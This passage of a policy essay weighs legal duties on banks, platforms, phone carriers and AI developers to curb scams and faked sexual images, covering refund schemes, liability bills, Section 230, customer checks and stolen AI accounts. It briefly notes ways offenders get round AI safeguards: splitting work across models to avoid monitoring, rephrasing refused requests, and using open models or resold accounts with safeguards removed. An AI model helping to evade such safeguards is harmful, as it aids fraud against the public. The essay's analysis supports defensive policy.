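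That is fairer to a company that did everything right, but much harder for the victim, who can't see the company's fraud controls. Australia's four largest banks had previously reimbursed only 2% to 5% of customers' scam losses, according to a 2023 review by the country's financial regulator. The government feared that guaranteed refunds would attract scammers. It is too early to judge the law, because its duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it. Reported losses fell by about 26% in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, before the framework existed. Voluntary work by banks and a new national anti-scam centre may have helped, so the fall suggests that prevention can reduce losses but isn't evidence that this law will work.

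European Union negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. Banks will have to refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank. A bank that refunds a victim of fraudulent content will be able to recover the money from a platform that knew about the content and didn't remove it. The largest platforms will also have to check that anyone advertising financial services is authorised to sell them. Companies will have well over a year to prepare after the rules are formally adopted, so there are no loss figures yet to judge the rules by.

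American proposals concentrate on advertising. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive. According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher rates as a deterrent. Even a tenth of that $16 billion would be far more than Meta could expect to lose from most lawsuits.

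The SCAM Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno introduced in early 2026, would require platforms to verify who their advertisers are and take reasonable steps against fraudulent ones. A 2024 bill, the Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, would have created a system of shared refunds in the United States similar to Britain's.

The FTC's rule against impersonating the government or a business has been in force since 2024. The agency has used it to secure more than $80 million for consumers and has removed 19 websites that posed as the FTC itself, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). By comparison, Google linked 1.59 million web addresses to the Outsider kit. In September 2026, the FTC asked for comments on whether the rule should also cover the way platforms optimise advertising, Newsroom America reports.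 Extending the rule this way would be a better use of the FTC's time than chasing fake FTC sites one by one, because advertising systems find the people most likely to click, and the people most likely to click on a scam are its likely victims.

### When the offender returns the same day

On September 4, 2024, the US government seized domains belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian influence operation that imitates news sites. Within a day, someone had registered 12 replacements, some of them seconds apart, with the same names but different endings, such as .cc or .so, according to DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024). A scammer or nudify operator could do the same, and each kind of duty deals with replacement domains differently.

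| Duty | What the company must do | Effect of a new name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove on notice | Take down what someone has reported | The duty starts again with the next report |
| Prevent in advance | Check customers and look for signs of fraud | The offender must pass the checks again |
| Pay the victim | Refund the loss | None |

Removal duties are least effective against operations at scale. If a platform deletes a fake investment advertisement and the scammer reposts it from a new account, someone has to find and report it again, and new victims may lose money in the meantime. The European rule that makes platforms pay has the same weakness, because a platform owes nothing for an advertisement it didn't know about.

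Platform duties work better against images. A platform can keep a digital fingerprint of a reported picture and recognise the same file whoever uploads it. But the Act only covers identical copies, so an uploader could get around it by cropping the picture or using an app to make another one. Some platforms already use fingerprints that also match slightly altered images, and others could too, though these would produce more mistakes.

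Prevention duties can make it harder for scammers to return after they are removed. If platforms require identification before advertising, a scammer needs a new identity for each account. Platforms can also compare payment cards, devices and the wording of advertisements to spot returning scammers. Document checks alone won't be enough, because stolen identities are for sale and AI makes convincing fake documents easier to produce. The checks also burden honest advertisers. A small charity or a dissident group may be unable or unwilling to hand over a government ID, although a platform could demand less from someone spending $20 than from someone spending $20,000.

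A duty to refund scam victims still applies when the scammer changes names. A British bank owes the money whether the scammer is using a first mule account or a fiftieth, and unlike most spammers, it can pay. The amount it owes also rises with each victim. But the scammer keeps the money unless the bank stops the payment, so refunds deter scammers only if they lead banks to block more scam payments.

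Blocking payments harms some honest customers. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days, and someone could lose a flat they were about to rent because of the delay. A bank that must repay half of any fraud through its accounts may also turn away people it finds hard to check, such as new immigrants. The £85,000 limit on repayment reduces that pressure while still covering more than 99% of claims.

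Refunds have no close equivalent for faked sexual images, but Congress could let victims claim a fixed sum from a platform that misses the 48-hour deadline, as the TCPA does for people who receive illegal calls. Victims can now only complain to the FTC, which decides whether to pursue the case. The sum would have to be modest, perhaps $1,000 for each day of delay, because a platform facing $150,000 for every missed request would have even more reason to delete whatever anyone reported.

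## Could AI developers be given the duties that phone companies have?

Phone companies must help trace illegal calls, and the FCC can cut off companies that don't. AI developers have no such duty. Google could close the Gemini accounts of Outsider's customers, but no law required it to look for those customers or to help a bank trace them.

Carriers and the big AI companies are both intermediaries with assets and staff in the United States, which is a reason to consider similar rules for both. The main difficulty is that an AI model usually helps earlier in a fraud than a carrier does. A robocall has to cross a carrier's network to reach the victim, so a carrier that refuses the call stops the fraud. Once a model has written a fake toll page, thieves can use the page for months without the model, and closing their account doesn't remove the copies they already have.

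The comparison with phone companies is closer when AI takes part in the fraud itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and people typing prompts into ChatGPT. Banning such a network's accounts can interrupt its conversations with victims, much as blocking a call does.

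### Phone networks and AI services compared

| | Phone networks | Hosted AI services | Downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers | More than 11,000 filings in the FCC's database | A few leading developers, and many companies that build on their models | Anyone with a copy |
| Identifying customers | Carriers must take effective steps to know who they serve | Often just an email address, phone number or payment card | There is no customer |
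| Tracing harm to a customer | Carrier by carrier, from call records | Only through the developer's own records | Usually impossible |
| Switching after a refusal | The caller needs another carrier in the database | Minutes, with a new account or another developer | Nobody can refuse |
| Cost of a wrongful refusal | The customer may lose contact with most other phones | The customer loses a tool, or sometimes the basis of a business | None |

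The small number of leading developers is the best argument for copying the carrier rules. Only three American companies, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, have the most advanced models, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A regulator could supervise three companies much more closely than the FCC supervises thousands of carriers. But a scammer doesn't need the most advanced model to make a phishing page, so there are far more than three adequate suppliers.

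AI services differ most from phone networks in tracing, because a model's output doesn't leave a trail of records as a call does. Developers can put a hidden mark in an AI-generated image, but ordinary text and computer code have no reliable equivalent. The driver who lost $400 to a fake toll page can't tell whether Gemini, another model or a person wrote it. To find out, an investigator would have to ask every developer to search its records for the page's code, and the developers would need to have kept those records. The records also contain lawful users' questions about their illnesses and debts, so storing them for years would intrude much more on privacy than storing a list of phone calls. It would be easier to justify requiring developers to answer questions about an account the police had already identified.

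Offenders who lose one service can also move to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some use different AI models at different stages of their work, so each developer sees only part of such an operation. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* adds that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid monitoring.

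One advantage AI companies have over carriers is that they can refuse a single request. A carrier doesn't listen to calls, so it has to judge a customer by patterns such as volume and then block the traffic. An AI service can decline to copy a bank's login page and still help the same person with a letter. A mistaken refusal therefore does much less harm than a mistaken block, although a thief can rephrase the request until the model produces the page.

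### What AI companies do now

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026, previous edition of the same page). The eightfold rise could mean more abuse, better detection or a wave of automatically created accounts. The totals also don't separate fraud from other breaches, such as using Anthropic's Claude models in a country where the company doesn't offer them.

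About 398,000 of the banned users appealed and 42,000 won, which is 11% of appeals but less than 0.4% of all bans. The share of bans that were mistaken could be higher, because a wrongly banned user may not bother to appeal the loss of a free account.

Even an accurate system would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, and 10,000 of them belong to scammers. A detector that catches 90% of scammers and flags one lawful user in a thousand would flag 9,000 scammers and about 100,000 lawful users. Banning everyone it flagged would be hard to defend, but asking them to verify their identity might be defensible.

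Some AI developers already check identities. Anthropic was introducing checks for certain uses by April 2026, according to its help page as reproduced in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued ID before giving them access to some of its models. Neither company checks everyone, and a check at sign-up wouldn't reveal if someone later stole the account.

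The companies also publish reports on the abuse they find. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, and offenders mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods. These reports contain evidence that a phone company would never have. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators of an online influence campaign asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. But each company chooses which cases to publish, so nobody can use the reports to estimate how much abuse it missed.

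Federal law already requires online providers, including AI companies, to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, though not to search for it. Anthropic sent 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matching uploads against known images. Congress could require similar reports of suspected fraud, but fraud is harder to recognise, since a request for a login page may come from a scammer or an honest web designer.

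### Negligence and defective products

Suppose a model did write the fake toll page, and the driver sues its developer for negligence. The driver would have to show that the developer owed a duty to a stranger, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. The developer would answer that a thief's crime caused it. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen, but they are reluctant to let strangers recover purely financial losses, such as the $400 stolen from the driver's card.

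Product liability claims have gone further when the person harmed was the chatbot's user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let claims for negligence and defective design proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The driver's case would be weaker because the driver never used the model, and the model did what its user asked.

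European law is also moving towards product liability. From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply a new directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money taken by a scammer, so it would not help the driver.

Congress has several proposals before it.

| Proposal | Main effect | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | Lets people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems | Introduced September 2025; not enacted |
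| Hawley-Murphy bill | Makes developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking | Introduced around October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Draft, October 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Requires the most advanced developers to guard against catastrophic risks | Under negotiation in September 2026; no text published then |
| House draft by Trahan and Obernolte | Blocks state AI laws for three years | Draft, June 2026 |

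The AI LEAD Act is the broadest of the liability bills. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it would let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a product that was dangerous when sold. The claimant would still have to prove proximate cause, a sufficiently direct link between the defect and the harm, so the driver would face the same argument about the thief. The bill is also more lenient on developers if someone else made a major unauthorised change to the product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* presents the bill mainly as a way to protect children online.

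The Hawley-Murphy bill would add criminal liability (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Its supporters are worried about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*), which is a different problem from a thief who asks a chatbot for a web page. The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, looks more useful to the driver because it is about harm to third parties (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

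The Senate negotiators' duty of care would not address phishing. Stan reports that it concerns catastrophes, and Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has mentioned biological and nuclear threats. It would also override state AI laws. So would the earlier House draft by Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the exceptions, victims could lose state-law claims before Congress gives them federal ones.

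None of these proposals is likely to become law before this Congress ends in January 2027. As of its last update in August, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act.

### What a developer knows about its users

The driver might argue that the developer knowingly helped the thief. *Cox v. Sony* limited contributory copyright liability to companies that intend infringement, and lawyers at Knobbe Martens think generative AI services may benefit too. Similarly, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided traffickers by supplying dealers they knew were selling to the traffickers. Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the gunmakers took part in the illegal sales intending to bring them about. A developer that knows only that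 some unidentified users are thieves has an even easier defence.

The FTC has a theory that requires less. It can act against a company for supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, even if someone else deceives the consumer. In September 2024 it used this theory against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could draft customer reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order that December banned it from selling any service for generating reviews. On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled the order, its first action under a White House plan to remove burdens on AI, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

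The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* keeps the theory that a supplier can break the law by writing deceptive marketing material for others, by selling an inherently deceptive product, or by supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, will use the product to deceive. The complaint against Rytr showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published them. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented in 2024 and now chairs the FTC, had argued that by the same reasoning, anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers, computers, smartphones" or other tools that people could use for false advertising would be breaking the law.

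The FTC was probably right that the complaint lacked evidence of any deception, but the comparison with pencils is poor because an AI company is better placed than a pencil maker to notice fraud. A pencil maker never sees what its customers write, whereas Rytr had records of what each user produced, and few people have honest reasons to want thousands of reviews.

What remains of the theory could apply to an AI developer. If a bank warned a developer that an account was producing fake login pages and the developer did nothing, it would have reason to know of the deception. That test is stricter for developers than the one in *Cox*. The seller of a phishing kit would fail it even without a warning, because the kit's purpose is deception. But the driver can't bring this claim, since only the FTC can enforce that part of the law.

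### Section 230 and a model's own words

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and a chatbot generates its own sentences, so its developer seems to be at least partly the author. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, have said they don't think it covers generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

Developers can reasonably respond that they are more like web hosts than authors, since courts have protected services that offer neutral tools and leave users to supply the unlawful part. The thief chooses which toll agency to impersonate, asks for the page and puts it online, while the model supplies code that might be lawful on the agency's own site. The argument is much weaker when the model itself generates the falsehood, such as a false accusation against a real person.

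Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but another senator blocked an attempt to pass it quickly that December. A clear exclusion would help people suing over what a chatbot told them. The driver would still face the bigger obstacle of proving that the developer caused the loss.

### Developer or user?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes one of the fullest cases for developer liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer whose system caused a catastrophe couldn't pay for it, so ordinary damages deter too little. Weil therefore wants strict liability for dangerous AI development, and punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster. In terms of the deterrence condition, the penalty has to come while the developer's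 assets, A, can still cover it.

Unlike a disaster, fraud causes many small losses that a large developer could afford to repay, so Weil's argument doesn't apply to phishing. But a developer still decides how much to spend on safeguards and pays nothing to the strangers who lose money when those safeguards fail.

Others would put liability on the user. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) compares an AI system to an agent working for a human principal, who would be strictly liable for the harm it does, as an employer is. This works well for a business that uses an AI agent to deal with its customers, because the business chose the task, profits from it and can pay. It does little about a phishing affiliate who is abroad and has no money. Congress could still make developers responsible for foreseeable criminal use if lawful businesses were liable for their agents.

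### Checking customers

Know-your-customer rules would avoid most of these arguments about fault. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed them in 2023 for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train advanced AI. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training very large models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, is still calling for a federal mandate, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). As one of the largest cloud companies, Microsoft would have to follow the rule too, but its smaller competitors might find the checks more expensive.

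These proposals are aimed mostly at rival countries and other developers of powerful AI. Phishing affiliates don't train models and need little computing power, so a rule that applied only to very large customers would miss them. Covering them would mean checking ordinary users of AI services, including students and people without government ID. The FCC has had to consider the same problem with prepaid phones.

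### Downloaded models and stolen accounts

The biggest objection to any of these duties is that criminals can use AI without being a developer's customers. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, and anyone with a suitable computer can download and use those files. The developer then has no account to ban, no record of requests and no supplier to warn. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so an American regulator would also have difficulty punishing their developers.

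Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyberattacks, gave strong evidence for this objection on November 24, 2026. It reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and attributed their speed and low cost partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). (An API lets one program use another, in this case an AI model.) Attackers often don't need the newest models. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

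Open models are also close behind the hosted ones. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026. It found that Kimi was competitive with American models only a month or two older on structured cybersecurity tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting new weaknesses. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier concludes that the big companies' safeguards won't work in the long term.

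Stolen access defeats customer checks in another way, because the account belongs to an honest customer who has already passed them. Underground "LLM mixers" pool stolen credentials and resell access to AI models, according to Juma's *The LLMJacked cloud bill is affecting SA organisations* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that the account holders can receive bills for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Buyers of the resold access needn't show ID, and the developer sees what looks like a busy corporate account.

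If duties applied only to hosted services, lawful users would have to go through the checks while careful criminals went elsewhere. Developers could no longer observe those criminals, and police and researchers would lose the evidence in the developers' reports. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes the many options offenders already have, including markets that sell models with their safeguards disabled.

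But the trade in stolen accounts is also evidence against the objection. Average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, according to a SecurityBrief report on Google research. If free models did everything criminals wanted, few would pay for stolen access to Claude or Gemini. Some buyers may live in countries that the companies don't serve, and running a large open model also costs money. Still, the prices suggest that buyers value hosted models and that access is becoming harder to get or more in demand.

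Developers could therefore make crime harder without being able to prevent it, as the British website blocks did with piracy. A duty to detect stolen accounts would be especially worthwhile because it would protect the customers who would be billed for the stolen use. An account that suddenly uses 50 times as much as normal should be easy to notice, and the company could pause it and call the customer. The NCSC says organisations could have prevented nearly all the cyberattacks it has seen by following good security practice, so duties on potential victims might prevent more attacks than duties on developers.

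### Hosts, payment companies and app stores

A phishing gang that runs a downloaded model still needs web addresses, a way to send texts and a way to spend stolen money. Duties on the companies that supply those services apply whichever model the gang uses, and even if it uses none. They also take effect while the fraud is going on, which is the main advantage of the carrier rules.

Some nudify apps also depend on app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 such apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. Both stores already had rules against this kind of sexual content, and both removed apps after the report. As with payment companies, a legal duty could lead the stores to look for violations sooner.

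States have taken two approaches. Minnesota's ban covers the tools themselves, and xAI's lawsuit may decide whether a state can do that. California targeted the companies that supply deepfake pornography sites. Under AB 621, in force since January 2026, a company that keeps providing services to such a site for 30 days after receiving evidence about it can be presumed to be helping knowingly. A bank or web host could obey this law without monitoring anyone and would know which customer to examine. California's approach should also be easier to defend in court, because it leaves general-purpose image software alone.

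Sites that distribute models are the weak point. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned image-making models designed to depict real people. By summer, according to the news site 404 Media, users had copied more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face. It would be reasonable to require distributors to remove a model built to undress a named actress after a complaint, because they can recognise such a model. But they can't tell who will use a general-purpose model for phishing, and removing every model that could write a convincing fake toll-payment page would mean removing nearly all of them.
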